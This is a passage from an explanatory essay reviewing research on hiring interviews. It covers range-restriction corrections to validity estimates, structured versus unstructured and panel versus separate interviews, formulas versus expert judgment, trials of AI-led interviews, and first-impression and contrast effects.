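To correct for range restriction, researchers compare the spread of test scores among employees with the spread among applicants. The narrower the employees' scores are by comparison, the larger the correction. In the simplest version, with r the observed correlation and u the employees' standard deviation divided by the applicants',

corrected validity = (r/u) / √(1 + r²(1/u² − 1))

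If the observed correlation is 0.30, the corrected validity is 0.42 with a u of 0.67 and 0.34 with a u of 0.86. Both values of u are estimates for the same set of old studies of an American government aptitude test. Hunter calculated the first in 1983, and Sackett and his co-authors derived the second from a 2019 reanalysis.

Few studies report u, so earlier reviewers applied the average from those that did to all the rest. Sackett and colleagues object that the studies that reported u were unusual. Most came from employers who had used the test to choose among applicants, which narrows the range of scores a lot. But about 80% of the studies in the reviews are "concurrent", meaning that researchers gave the test to existing employees whom the employer had hired in some other way.

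Hiring by some other method narrows the range of test scores much less. Suppose an employer hired the top tenth of applicants on a measure that correlates at 0.50 with the test. If scores on both followed bell curves, the spread of test scores among those hired would still be 89% of the spread among all applicants. At a correlation of 0.30, it would be 96%. Sackett and colleagues therefore left out the correction wherever they saw no sound basis for estimating it, accepting that their figures might be slightly too low.

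Oh, Le and Roth (2023), in *Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation*, replied that concurrent studies can suffer from serious range restriction too. Sackett and colleagues agree that this is possible, but say it happens only when the test correlates above about 0.70 with the original hiring method and the employer hires a tenth of applicants or fewer. They think it implausible that the average study meets both conditions. *Response to speculations about concurrent validities in selection* adds that the range can also shrink when employers dismiss weak recruits and promote strong ones, or when the best candidates turn the job down.

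Other critics argued that both kinds of study find similar validities, so both must suffer from similar range restriction. *A reply to commentaries on "Revisiting the design of selection systems"*, by Sackett, Berry and colleagues, cites figures from one of the reviews those critics had relied on. In that review, cognitive tests had an average observed validity of 0.34 among existing employees, 0.30 among applicants whose employers hadn't used the test to select, and 0.26 among applicants whose employers had. This is the pattern Sackett and his co-authors would expect, although the differences are modest.

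The most important objection for interviews comes from Bobko, Roth and colleagues (2025), who call the new ranking "flawed and misleading" in *The need for "Considered Estimation" versus "Conservative Estimation"*, partly because two uncorrected figures may differ in range restriction rather than validity. Most employers already hire with unstructured interviews, so their employees have all done fairly well in one. This could make unstructured interviews look worse than they are. Schmidt, Oh and Shaffer (2016) used a heavier correction than Sackett's and estimated that structured and unstructured interviews both have a validity of 0.58.

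If the 0.19 includes no correction for range restriction, u in the formula above would have to be about 0.42 for range restriction to explain the whole gap between 0.19 and 0.42. That is roughly the value that would result if every employer had hired the top tenth of applicants on their interview scores alone. Some employers come close to that, but the average one surely doesn't. So structured interviews probably are better, though nobody has established by how much. The experiments on predicting grades, which did not depend on this correction, also found unstructured interviews to be of little use.

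### What a validity of 0.42 means for a hiring manager

To see what a correlation means in practice, suppose a manager hires the ten applicants out of 100 with the highest interview scores. Half of the 100 would perform better than the average applicant. If scores and performance both follow bell curves, the manager can expect the following.

| Validity | Above-average performers among the ten hires | Chance that the better-scored of two random applicants is the better performer |
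|---|---|---|
| 0 (drawing lots) | 5.0 | 50% |
| 0.19 (unstructured, 2022 estimate) | 6.3 | 56% |
| 0.38 (unstructured, 1998 estimate) | 7.6 | 62% |
| 0.42 (structured, 2022 estimate) | 7.9 | 64% |
| 0.51 (structured, 1998 estimate) | 8.4 | 67% |

On the 2022 estimates, a manager who switches from unstructured to structured interviews gets between one and two more good employees out of ten. That is a large improvement for the work of writing down some questions and a scoring guide. But about two of the ten would still be below average, and a manager using structured interviews to choose between two random applicants would pick the worse one more than a third of the time. A manager who remembers a few such mistakes could easily conclude that the method doesn't work.

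"Better" here mostly means better in a supervisor's judgment, and *Revisiting predictor criterion construct congruence* notes that likability can sway supervisors just as it sways interviewers. Structure should reduce this problem in the interview, but the supervisor's impressions over the following year remain unstructured.

### The parts of a structured interview

In a structured interview, the employer works out what the job requires, writes questions about those requirements and asks every candidate the same ones. Typical questions ask for an example of past behaviour ("tell me about a time when…") or describe a situation from the job and ask what the candidate would do. Interviewers may be allowed to ask follow-up questions, but only to get a fuller answer on the same point.

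The other parts concern scoring. Interviewers rate each answer or trait separately before moving on to the next, using a guide that describes what a poor, a fair and a good answer contains. The employer then adds up the ratings. Kahneman's army interview had most of these features, but interviewers chose how to word the questions.

The best-known evidence on how much structure interviews need is a 1994 meta-analysis by Allen Huffcutt and Winfred Arthur. They sorted interviews into four levels according to how far the employer had standardised the questions and scoring. From the least to the most structured level, the estimated validities were 0.20, 0.35, 0.56 and 0.57. The pattern is more informative than the exact values, which include the kind of correction that Sackett and colleagues dispute. The second level, which standardised little more than the topics, brought less than half the benefit.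 Nearly all the rest came at the third level, where employers wrote the questions in advance but interviewers could still choose among them and ask follow-ups. The fourth level, which allowed neither, did hardly any better.

This suggests that interviewers can choose among prepared questions and follow up on the answers without losing much, but that a shared list of topics isn't enough. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of any single feature, because employers who standardise their questions usually standardise the scoring too.

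The content of the questions seems to matter too. Sackett and colleagues point out that the methods at the top of their list, including structured interviews, job knowledge tests and work samples, are mostly specific to the job. Tests of general traits do less well. An employer can't get this benefit by copying somebody else's questions, and careless design may be one reason the validity of structured interviews varies so much. For an accelerator, a job-specific question might ask founders to describe the last five customers they spoke to and what they changed as a result. A general question such as "How resilient are you?" would tell the judges little.

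### Formulas against judgment

After interviewers score candidates separately, someone has to combine their scores with the test results and the CV. In 2013, Nathan Kuncel and colleagues reviewed studies that compared two ways of combining the same kinds of data about applicants, by formula and by expert judgement. The average validity for predicting job performance was 0.44 for formulas and 0.28 for experts. The experts often knew the job and the organisation well, and some had information about the candidates that the formula did not use.

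A formula can be more accurate than an expert even when it is modeled on the expert's reasoning. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) describes a 1970 study in which the psychologist Lewis Goldberg had 29 clinicians diagnose patients as psychotic or neurotic from 11 scores on a personality test. He estimated how much weight each clinician gave each score and used these weights to build a formula for that clinician. On new cases, the formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they were based on. Each formula kept its clinician's mistakes about how much each score mattered, but applied the same weights every time.

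The effect of this inconsistency on validity is easy to calculate. Suppose a formula has a validity of 0.44, and an expert's ratings differ from the formula's only by random noise and correlate with them at 0.64. The expert's validity is then 0.44 × 0.64, or about 0.28. Noise alone could therefore produce a gap as large as the one Kuncel and colleagues found, although experts presumably also weight some of the evidence wrongly.

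Some comparisons unfairly favor formulas because researchers test the formula on the same employees they used to fit its weights, which makes it look better than it is. An accelerator with 12 companies per cohort couldn't estimate good weights, but it can take a plain average, as the Israeli army did. This is less accurate than using ideal weights but just as consistent.

Many employers compromise by showing managers a score and letting them make exceptions. Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li tested this compromise in *Discretion in Hiring* (2018), using data from 15 companies that had introduced a job test for low-skilled service work. The test rated applicants green, yellow or red, and managers could hire a yellow applicant while a green one was available. Managers who overrode the score ended up with employees who left sooner than the algorithm's choices would have, according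 to the summary in *Better Together* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025). If managers had been acting on useful private knowledge, those who made more exceptions should have hired employees who stayed at least as long as other managers' hires.

Employers care about how well people work as well as how long they stay, so a manager could reasonably prefer somebody who works well for six months to somebody who works badly for a year. Hoffman, Kahn and Li found no sign of such a trade-off in the productivity data they had. The jobs were also routine, and the test's makers could learn from a large number of past employees. A manager filling an unusual post, for which there was little past data, might have better reasons to make an exception.

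The army interviewers' intuition was useful, but it affected each recruit's final score by a fixed and limited amount, and they used it only after making six separate ratings. The managers in Hoffman's study could set the test result aside completely whenever they chose. An investment committee that wants to use its intuition could therefore ask each partner for an overall score after the separate ratings and count it as one more item in the average. It could still allow overrides for "broken legs" such as fraud.

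### Interviews led by AI

Recent field trials have used AI to ask applicants standard questions. Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, randomly assigned about 70,000 applicants for customer-service jobs in the Philippines to a human interviewer, an AI voice agent or a choice between them. The recruiters and the AI followed the same guide, and recruiters made all the hiring decisions. Of the applicants interviewed by the AI, 9.73% got an offer, compared with 8.70% of those interviewed by a human. The AI-interviewed applicants were also 17% more likely to start work and stay for at least a month. The paper's 2026 revision reports no decline in the productivity of the people hired. Aka and colleagues had 1,108 applicants for technical jobs complete a structured AI interview, and showed the resulting reports to only some of the recruiters. Hiring managers then interviewed the shortlisted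 candidates without knowing which recruiters had seen the reports. They passed 46% of the candidates chosen with a report and 29% of the others. Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026), in *A Brave New World of Hiring*, had an AI tool and professional recruiters score the same recorded answers, and the AI's scores were at least twice as good at predicting the applicants' employment a year later. But requiring a recorded interview more than halved the share of applicants who continued, and many of the best-qualified dropped out.

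The largest of these trials compared two structured interviews, so it doesn't show how much structure helps. Much of the 17% gain came from recruiters making more offers. Among people who had accepted an offer, those interviewed by the AI were 6% more likely to be employed a month later. The trial does show that people follow interview guides loosely. Only 39% of the human-led interviews covered enough of the required topics and had a natural opening and ending, compared with 42% of the AI-led ones. An employer may believe that it uses structured interviews when most of its interviewers are leaving things out.

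### When to trust an expert's intuition

Experienced interviewers and investors may accept all this for routine hiring but still say they can recognise an exceptional person. Some experts do have such intuitions. The psychologist Gary Klein studied commanders of firefighting crews, who usually thought of a single plan, imagined how it would play out and acted on it. Nurses in neonatal intensive care could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before the blood tests came back positive. Kahneman had spent his career documenting failures of intuition, but when he and Klein began writing about their disagreement, they found they mostly agreed.

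In their view, people develop skilled intuition only if the environment contains valid cues, meaning signs regularly connected with what happens next. People also need an adequate opportunity to learn those cues through practice and good feedback. Outcomes don't have to be certain. Poker players can become skilled because good bets win more often over many hands, even though any one of them may lose. A stock trader can be just as experienced but have no valid cues to learn, since the market price already reflects any public information that predicts how a stock will do.

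Kahneman and Klein cite a 1992 review by James Shanteau, who listed occupations in which experienced people perform well or badly. He put livestock judges, test pilots and chess masters in the first group, and personnel selectors in the second, along with stockbrokers, clinical psychologists and college admissions officers. People who choose other people seem to have trouble with at least one of the conditions for developing expertise, because feedback on the people they chose comes late, if at all, and they get none on the people they rejected.

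An assessor's track record is better evidence of accuracy than their confidence. In the army, Kahneman also assessed candidates for officer training, and he felt sure he knew how each of them would turn out. The training school's feedback showed that the assessments had almost no validity, yet he felt just as sure about the next candidate. He and Klein think that people's confidence often depends on how well the information fits together, so a few flimsy but consistent facts can produce a very strong intuition.

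Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who seemed able to sense which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, and because he didn't wash his hands between patients, he spread the infection and his predictions usually came true. Investors may be in a similar position. If a partner backs a founder on instinct, the founder gets money, advice and introductions, which make the company more likely to succeed whether or not the instinct was sound.

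The best defence of an investor's intuition is that she may be skilled at part of the job. Kahneman and Klein call this "fractionated expertise" and think it is the rule among professionals. Auditors, for example, may be good at judging accounts receivable and much worse at spotting fraud. A partner who has watched hundreds of companies try to sell software might well recognise an unrealistic sales forecast, because she learns within a few months whether the customers signed. She has far less practice at recognising a company that will be worth billions, since she may have seen only two in her career.

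Expert intuition and structured scoring can also work together. The neonatal nurses couldn't at first explain how they recognised an infection. Researchers questioned them about particular babies and listed the signs they had been responding to, some of which were missing from the medical literature. A training programme then taught the signs to new nurses. If a partner at an accelerator is good at judging founders, her colleagues could question her about past cases in the same way, turn what she notices into questions and score every founder on them.

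## Panel interviews compared with single interviewers

An employer that uses structured interviews still has to decide how many people should conduct them. A panel of three takes up three people's time for an interview that one person could conduct. McDaniel, Whetzel and colleagues (1994), in *The Validity of Employment Interviews*, point out that panels must therefore predict performance better than single interviewers to be worth their cost. Evidence that they do is surprisingly hard to find. Dixon, Tomlinson and colleagues (2002), in *The Panel Interview*, describe the earlier reviews as conflicting on both the reliability and the validity of panels.

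### Validity with one interviewer and with several

Willi Wiesner and Steven Cronshaw published the first large comparison in 1988, using 150 validity figures from earlier studies. McDaniel and colleagues made the same comparison in 1994 with a larger collection of studies. From that collection, the table below includes only the studies that measured job performance. All the validities are averages of the observed correlations, before any correction.

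| Interview | Wiesner and Cronshaw, one interviewer | Wiesner and Cronshaw, panel | McDaniel and colleagues, one interviewer | McDaniel and colleagues, panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.25 (61 samples) | 0.20 (35 samples) |
| Unstructured | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.18 (19 samples) | 0.18 (15 samples) |

Neither meta-analysis found any advantage for panels in structured interviews. In unstructured interviews, panels had almost twice the validity of single interviewers in the 1988 meta-analysis but the same validity in the 1994 one.

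The conflict already appears in the uncorrected figures, and both teams' corrections multiplied the average validity by about 1.8, so statistical corrections can't explain it. The choice of studies probably matters more. The two collections had only 59 studies in common, and Wiesner and Cronshaw mixed studies of job performance with studies of training results and of how long people stayed. The two teams sometimes recorded different numbers for the same study. If interviewers had rated several traits, Wiesner and Cronshaw used the overall rating, while McDaniel and colleagues combined the trait ratings. With 19 samples in one group and 15 in the other, a handful of unusual employers could also change the averages a lot.

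Averaging several opinions can't explain the 1988 result for unstructured interviews either. McDaniel and colleagues found that different people's ratings of the same unstructured interview typically correlate at 0.68. With that much agreement, the formula for the value of another judge gives an increase in validity from 0.11 to only about 0.13, even for an infinitely large panel. Most of the rise to 0.21 must have come from something else, such as panels being better prepared, or from luck.

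The overall comparison that McDaniel and colleagues published in 1994 makes panels look worse than they probably are. Across all interviews, they estimated a corrected validity of 0.43 for single interviewers and 0.32 for panels. But about 70% of the people whom panels interviewed had an unstructured interview, compared with about 16% of those who met a single interviewer (excluding interviews the researchers couldn't classify). If panels had used structured interviews as often as single interviewers did, the gap would have been about 0.07 instead of 0.11.

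Among structured interviews, the corrected validity was 0.46 for one interviewer and 0.38 for a panel. This gap could well be due to chance, since results varied so much between employers. Validity also varied less for panels. McDaniel and colleagues estimated that nine in ten structured panel interviews have a validity above 0.15, compared with 0.08 for structured interviews with one interviewer. An employer who mainly wants to avoid a useless interview might reasonably prefer a panel.

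The bigger problem is that these studies compare different employers. Where a sample had results for both formats, McDaniel and colleagues kept only the single-interviewer result, so their averages include no comparison of the same applicants in both formats. Many of the structured panels were civil service examination boards, which differ from a company's hiring manager in many ways besides the number of interviewers.

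In a master's thesis, *Panel versus individual interviews*, Guilford (1997) reanalysed 204 validity figures from a similar set of studies and tested four explanations for the apparent superiority of single interviewers.

The only explanation that held up was that the single interviewers were more likely to be trained or experienced. Single interviewers were ahead only in predicting training results. For job performance, panels of more than three people did better than one interviewer. This contradicts the 1994 averages, although the data were similar, so the comparison evidently depends a lot on how researchers sort the studies.

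### Agreed ratings and averaged ratings

Panels might do poorly because of how they combine their members' opinions. Wiesner and Cronshaw's results favour discussion. In their meta-analysis, structured panels that settled on an agreed rating (a consensus rating) had a corrected validity of 0.64, the highest of any group. Applying their average correction to all structured panels gives about 0.60, so the panels that combined ratings in other ways, such as averaging, must have had a validity below 0.60.

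This is evidence against the view that panels should never reach a score through discussion, but it is weaker than it looks. The same correction gives about 0.63 for a single structured interviewer, so panels that agreed on a rating only did as well as one person. This is also another comparison between employers, and an organisation that requires three interviewers to justify a joint rating may train them better and write better questions.

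Elaine Pulakos and colleagues avoided that problem in *Individual Differences in Interviewer Ratings* (1996) by comparing agreed and averaged ratings within one structured interview programme, so the questions, interviewers and candidates were the same for both. The two kinds of rating predicted job performance about equally well. This suggests that much of the advantage in the 1988 figures came from differences between employers. However, the interview was highly standardised, so interviewers had less to correct through discussion. Panels with looser interviews might gain or lose more from comparing notes.

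Conway, Jako and Goodman (1995) studied reliability instead, in a meta-analysis of 111 figures for agreement between interviewers. They found that multiple ratings were useful when combined by a formula, but found no evidence that they were useful when combined subjectively. More reliable scores are not necessarily more valid, so this doesn't overturn Wiesner and Cronshaw's result, but it fits the wider finding that formulas combine information about applicants better than experts do.

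*Do consensus meetings undermine the validity of assessment centres?* reports observations from recordings of real meetings, in which assessors who had watched candidates do a series of exercises tried to agree on the results. In one transcript, assessors argued from their general impressions to persuade one another and the chair to appoint particular candidates, and senior assessors used their rank. One transcript can't show how common this is or whether it made the decisions worse, but the exercises weren't designed to measure general impressions or seniority.

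If the two methods predict equally well, averaging has practical advantages. It needs no meeting, and it leaves a record of who disagreed, which the organisation can later compare with how candidates performed. An agreed rating, however, is easier to defend to a rejected candidate and may make the panel more committed to the person it hires.

### Agreement in one room and across separate meetings

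How panels combine scores seems to matter less than the fact that all the panelists watched the same conversation. Researchers usually measure agreement between interviewers by correlating the scores of people who sat in on the same interview. Less often, they correlate the scores from two interviews that each candidate had on different occasions with different interviewers.

McDaniel and colleagues found an average reliability of 0.81 for people rating the same interview. When their article was accepted, they had found only one figure for separate interviews, but Conway then told them of 41 more, which averaged 0.52. *Employment Interview Reliability*, a newer meta-analysis of 125 figures covering 32,428 people, found a similar gap, with 0.74 for panels and 0.44 for separate interviews.

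Interviewers agree less when they see a candidate separately because they are judging different performances. The candidate may remember a good example on Tuesday that she forgot on Monday, or warm to one interviewer and not to another. The interviewers may also ask about different things. Panel members all watch the same interview, so averaging their scores can't cancel out these effects.

Based on the newer figures, about 44% of the variation in a single interviewer's scores reflects something about the candidate that another interviewer would also see on another day. Another 30% (0.74 minus 0.44) comes from the particular conversation, and the remaining 26% is disagreement between people who heard the same answers. Holding separate interviews reduces both of these last two sources of variation, while adding people to the panel reduces only the disagreement.

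McDaniel and colleagues attribute the disagreement that comes from the conversation itself to changes in applicants' answers between occasions. Some of it must also come from the interviewers' questions, because Conway and colleagues found that standardising the questions made more difference to agreement across separate interviews than within panels. Panel members all hear the same questions, even if nobody prepared them. Judge, Higgins and Cable, in *The Employment Interview*, cite Conway's reliabilities for individual interviews as 0.59 when highly structured and 0.37 when unstructured. Organisations therefore have more reason to prepare questions for separate interviews than for panels.

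The averaging formula can be used to estimate the validity of the average score in each format from these correlations, which are 0.74 in a joint interview and 0.44 across separate ones. If one interviewer's score has a validity of 0.30 in either format, and the interviewers score independently, the average score would have the following validity.

| Number of interviewers | One joint interview | Separate interviews |
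|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| 5 | 0.34 | 0.40 |
| No limit | 0.35 | 0.45 |

Two people who meet the candidate separately do slightly better than a joint panel of any size. The table also helps explain why a benefit from panels was so hard to detect in the meta-analyses. Three interviewers in one room would raise validity by only about a tenth, and the much larger differences between employers can easily hide a gain that small.

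The numbers depend on separate interviews being as informative as a joint one. That is plausible if each lasts as long as the joint interview, but then a candidate with three interviewers spends three hours being interviewed instead of one, although the organisation spends the same number of staff hours. Splitting one hour into three 20-minute interviews uses a third of the staff time, but each interviewer learns less and has little time for follow-up questions. Interviewers who talk between the meetings would also lose some of the benefit, since the second would arrive already expecting to be impressed or disappointed.

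A joint panel has advantages that the formula leaves out. An engineer can follow up on an answer that her colleague in marketing would have accepted, and nobody has to rely on someone else's account of what the candidate said. These are good reasons to have a second interviewer for technical questions, but weaker reasons to have five for the whole interview.

### The multiple mini-interview

Medical schools have taken separate interviews much further with the multiple mini-interview, developed at McMaster University in Canada. Applicants move around a circuit of short stations, each with its own examiner and task, such as discussing an ethical problem or dealing with an actor who plays an upset colleague. The examiners score what they see at their own station without knowing how the applicant did at the others, and the school then adds up the scores.

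Kevin Eva and colleagues reported a trial with 117 applicants and ten stations in *An admissions OSCE* (2004). (An OSCE is a clinical exam that uses a similar circuit.) The reliability of the total score was 0.65, which implies a correlation of only about 0.16 between the scores from any two stations, so an applicant who did very well at one station was often ordinary at the next. Eva and colleagues found that the variation in how particular applicants did at particular stations was larger than the variation between applicants overall.

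A correlation of 0.16 between stations means that a single short conversation is an unreliable basis for judging an applicant, however many people listen to it. But it also means that each station adds a lot of new information. By the averaging formula, the total from ten stations would have about twice the validity of one station's score. At eight minutes a station, ten stations take 80 minutes of examiners' time per applicant, slightly less than the 90 minutes a panel of three would spend on a half-hour interview.

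The reliability of 0.65 is respectable but not exceptional. Three ordinary job interviews whose scores correlated at 0.44 would have a combined reliability of 0.70. This comparison slightly disadvantages the mini-interview, because medical schools invite only applicants who have passed an academic screen, and a narrower range of applicants lowers reliability. Still, it suggests that the benefit comes from judging people on several separate occasions, and that an employer could get much of it without a ten-station circuit.

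The evidence on validity is encouraging but harder to interpret. When Eva and colleagues followed McMaster's first students, the mini-interview best predicted their scores in a clinical exam, while earlier grades most consistently predicted their scores in written exams. This fits the earlier finding that admission interviews predict ratings on the wards better than they predict exam results. The format may also have contributed, because the clinical exam, like the mini-interview, was a series of short encounters in front of examiners.

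A larger study, published by Eva and colleagues in 2012, was able to include applicants McMaster had rejected, because many of them went to other Canadian medical schools and later took the same national licensing exams. Of the 1,071 people McMaster interviewed in 2004 and 2005, the researchers found scores for 751 on the first exam, which tests knowledge and clinical decisions, and for 623 on the second, which uses simulated patients. Accepted applicants averaged 531 on the first exam, compared with 515 for rejected applicants, and 563 on the second, compared with 544.

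Those differences are statistically significant but modest, and they cannot be attributed to the interview alone, because McMaster combined interview scores by formula with grades and an autobiographical essay, giving academic and non-academic measures equal weight. The study is better evidence that the whole selection process worked than that the mini-interview improved it. It also did not compare the circuit with a traditional panel, so the reliability figures are still the main evidence for preferring separate interviews to a joint one.

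The American accelerator whose records Fitzgerald and Ray studied invited founders to half-hour interviews with all available staff. It could instead have had three staff members meet each founder separately, one to ask about customers, one about the product and one about how the founders work together, and then averaged their scores. The interviewers would probably agree less than they did in joint interviews, partly because each would have heard about different things. Lower agreement would not by itself show that the new system was failing, and an accelerator that dropped the system for that reason would lose the independent information it provided.

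## First impressions in interviews and pitches

Interviewers who meet a founder separately may still each make up their minds in the first minute. That impression can affect the final score because they may ask a founder they like different questions or judge the same answer more generously. They may also let one good trait, such as a confident manner, raise their ratings of the others.

The impression may also be right. Someone who explains her product clearly in the first minute will probably explain it clearly to customers too. It is hard to tell how much of an impression's influence comes from real information like this.

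### How soon interviewers decide

Judge and colleagues cite research in which interviewers reached a final decision after an average of four minutes of a 30-minute interview. Newer data suggest that most decisions take longer. In *How quickly do interviewers reach decisions?* (Frieder, Van Iddekinge and Raymark, 2015), 166 experienced interviewers met 691 students in 30-minute slots at a university career fair and noted after each interview when they had made up their minds. They decided within the first minute only about 5% of the time and were still undecided at the end of the interview over 20% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *For Job Interviews, Earlier in the Day May Be Better*. Government Executive's *Here’s How Quickly Interviewers Decide Whether or Not to Hire Someone* (2015) reports that about 30% of decisions came within the first five minutes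 and 59.9% within 15.

Snap decisions were therefore a sizable minority. The interviewers reported these times themselves, and people who like to think of themselves as open-minded may say they decided later than they did. An interviewer who decides late may also have spent the earlier minutes justifying a quick impression, as Kahneman suspects. Interviewers decided faster if they made small talk or had more experience, but Frieder and her co-authors couldn't tell whether slower decisions were better.

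### How an impression changes the interview

Dougherty, Turban and Callender (1994), in *Confirming First Impressions in the Employment Interview*, studied three interviewers at one company. The interviewers formed a first impression of each applicant from the application form and test scores, then taped the interview. Coders who analysed 79 of the tapes found that interviewers with a good first impression behaved more warmly towards the applicant. These interviewers also did more to sell the company and told the applicant more about it, as Judge and colleagues note. This leaves less time for the applicant to answer questions, so interviewers may learn least about the people they are most likely to hire.

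An employer's warmth also tends to make the candidate warmer in return, according to a textbook from Whatcom Community College, which cites a 1977 experiment by Snyder, Tanke and Berscheid. In the experiment, men talked by telephone to women they had never met, after seeing a photograph that they wrongly believed showed the woman on the line. Listeners who later heard only the women's side thought the women were friendlier if the man had seen an attractive photograph. An interviewer could therefore describe a candidate's behaviour accurately and still misjudge her, because part of that behaviour is a response to his own manner.

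Dougherty and colleagues studied only three interviewers, so they show that this can happen in real hiring but not how often it does. Fixed questions should prevent much of it, since they give every candidate the same chance to answer. But most structured interviews start with a few minutes of small talk, and the impression formed then could still affect how the interviewer scores the answers.

In *Initial evaluations in the interview* (Barrick, Swider and Stewart, 2010), internship candidates who made a better impression during the small talk got higher scores at the end of the structured interview (a correlation of 0.42) and more offers (0.22). The impression could account for about 18% of the variation in final scores. This doesn't prove that it changed how interviewers heard the answers, because good candidates may be good at both small talk and answering questions.

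Other evidence fits the idea that interviewers hear what they expect to hear. Phillips and Dipboye (1989), in *Correlational tests of predictions from a process model of the interview*, surveyed the manager and the applicant after each of 164 interviews. The results supported a model in which managers' impressions from before the interview bias both how they run it and how they interpret the answers. But this was also a survey, and applicants with good files may interview well simply because they are good applicants.

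### One impression across many traits

The halo effect is the spread of an impression from one trait to others. The largest body of evidence on it at work is *First Impressions at Work*, a meta-analysis of 204 samples from 145 studies that Brian Swider and colleagues published in August 2026. In it, people's ratings of supposedly different traits were consistently and often strongly correlated. Swider said in HRD's *Your looks matter more than your resume, workplace study finds* that even warmth and competence tend to blur together in a first meeting, and that people very rarely find somebody very clever without liking them.

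This is a problem for any selector who scores founders on separate attributes. Suppose a judge rates a founder on six traits and the ratings correlate at 0.70, mostly because of one overall impression. By the formula for combining judges, the six ratings are equivalent to only about 1.3 independent ones. If the judge separated the traits well enough to lower the correlation to 0.30, the six ratings would be equivalent to 2.4. Kahneman's army interviewers scored each trait before asking about the next, which should help, but it can't remove an impression the interviewer formed before the first question.

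In the meta-analysis, communication style, such as tone of voice and facial expression, had the strongest and most consistent effect on first impressions, followed by physical appearance. What the person said, or what was on their CV, had the least effect. People's impressions from the first few minutes correlated at 0.51 with their impressions of the same person at least a month later.

Early impressions also correlated with outcomes such as hiring and performance ratings, at about 0.5 in the first few minutes and 0.3 after a month. These figures aren't comparable with the validities of selection methods, most of which are lower, because hiring decisions and supervisors' ratings are themselves judgments by people who have formed an impression. The University of Florida's *First impressions at work drive hiring, promotions* (2026) acknowledges that the analysis cannot show that first impressions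 cause the later outcomes.

### Real information in small talk

When two interviewers meet a candidate separately and form similar impressions, their agreement is evidence that those impressions are not pure error. Barrick, Swider and Stewart used this to distinguish different parts of an impression. How competent a candidate seemed during the small talk explained an extra 5% of the variation in later evaluations, beyond how much the interviewer liked the candidate or felt similar to them. This was true whether the same interviewer or a separate one made the evaluation. Liking and similarity did not carry over to other interviewers in this way, so they look more like one interviewer's personal taste.

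This is a sensible test, but two interviewers may agree only because they both favour a certain accent. In a follow-up, *Candidate characteristics driving initial impressions during rapport building*, Barrick, Dustin and colleagues tried to find out what shapes the impressions. According to *Interview decisions are influenced by initial rapport* (2011), they gave 135 students two structured interviews each, with different business professionals. They concluded that the characteristics interviewers notice during small talk affect later scores, whether or not those characteristics are clearly relevant to the job.

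Swider, Barrick and Harris (2016), in *Initial impressions*, used 163 mock interviews to divide the influence of the early impression into a part that overlapped with the job-related content of the interview and a part that did not. A significant portion overlapped, so the interviewers had noticed in the small talk some of the same things that the formal questions were meant to reveal. Candidates' self-promotion and other efforts to look good did not fully explain the influence.

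Their other test used the order of the questions. Every candidate got the same 12 questions in the same order, and the interviewers scored each answer. Swider told HRD that the impression from the small talk was strongly related to scores on the first handful of questions but basically unrelated to scores on the last handful. If the impression had captured a lasting ability that all 12 questions measured, it should have predicted the late scores about as well as the early ones. The drop suggests that some of the early relationship came from the impression biasing the scores, and that this bias wore off as the interviewers heard more. But since the order never changed, the early questions could also have tested the skills people show in small talk more than the later ones did. Randomizing the order would separate the two explanations.

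Even a temporary effect matters, because the final score is usually an average over all the questions. Swider says it was enough to move candidates across the cutoff for the top 20%, who would get a second interview. According to the British Psychological Society, he and his colleagues suggest that interviewers either start with a few questions that don't count, so that the effect falls on those, or openly rate the first impression on qualities the job needs, such as eloquence.

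One employer with many customer-facing jobs did the latter. According to Swider, its data showed that candidates who scored well on first impressions tended to perform better once hired. HRD gives no figures, and a company that sets out to hire charming people may also rate them generously. Still, the first impression a receptionist or salesperson makes is plausibly a small sample of the work itself, and the same applies to the selling part of a founder's job.

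### The candidate before

A first impression also depends on whom the interviewer has just met, a form of occasion noise. Radbruch and Schiprowski (2024), in *Interview Sequences and the Formation of Subjective Assessments*, studied about 37,000 real interviews, some for a prestigious German study grant and the rest for jobs and internships at a large consulting company. The order of candidates was close to random in both settings. Radbruch and Schiprowski measured each candidate's quality by the other two assessors' ratings, since those assessors had seen different people beforehand.

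| | Study grant | Consulting company |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews | 29,466 | 8,423 |
| Interviews in a typical sequence | 12 | 3 |
| Candidates who got a yes vote | 37% | 31% |
| Drop in the chance of a yes after another yes | 6 points | 13 points |

At the consulting company, a candidate had roughly a 35% chance of a yes if the interviewer had just turned somebody down, and 22% if the interviewer had just said yes. For the grant, following a successful candidate hurt a candidate's chances about as much as getting an interviewer one standard deviation stricter than average, and at the company the equivalent was about two standard deviations. The effect also appeared in the final decisions, where each extra yes for a preceding candidate cut the chance of getting in by about a fifth.

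The interviewers had no quota to fill, so accepting one good candidate did not require them to turn down the next. Radbruch and Schiprowski think the interviewers compared each candidate with whoever came most easily to mind, usually the last one they had met. The effect was stronger when the two candidates had more in common, such as gender or field of study. It was weaker after a break of an hour or more, and it shrank as interviewers met more people, from about ten points at the start of a grant sequence to three at the end. That decline probably explains why the effect was larger at the company, where sequences were short.

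In 2013, Simonsohn and Gino found a related effect in about 9,000 MBA admissions interviews conducted by 31 interviewers. The more applicants an interviewer had already favoured on a given day, the worse the next applicant's chances were. They call this narrow bracketing, because interviewers seem to aim for a certain number of positive decisions each day even though applicants compete with the whole year's pool. A daily target can't easily explain the German results, however, because every earlier yes that day would count equally, whereas in the German study the immediately preceding candidate mattered most.

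Interviewers can't easily correct for these effects. Those with more experience or training were no less affected, and a warning about contrast effects in the grant programme's briefings made no detectable difference, although the data could not rule out a reduction of less than half. Simulations suggest that putting dissimilar candidates next to each other would reduce the effect by about 40%. Halving the effect on final decisions by adding interviewers would take about ten independent interviews per candidate, instead of three assessments.

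Averaging interviewers' scores reduces the influence of the previous candidate only because different interviewers have just met different people. When a whole panel meets candidates in the same order, every member has the same previous candidate in mind, and the error no longer cancels. The American accelerator that put all available staff in each interview ran this risk. It could have avoided the same problem at the earlier stage, when judges read written applications, by giving each judge a different random order.

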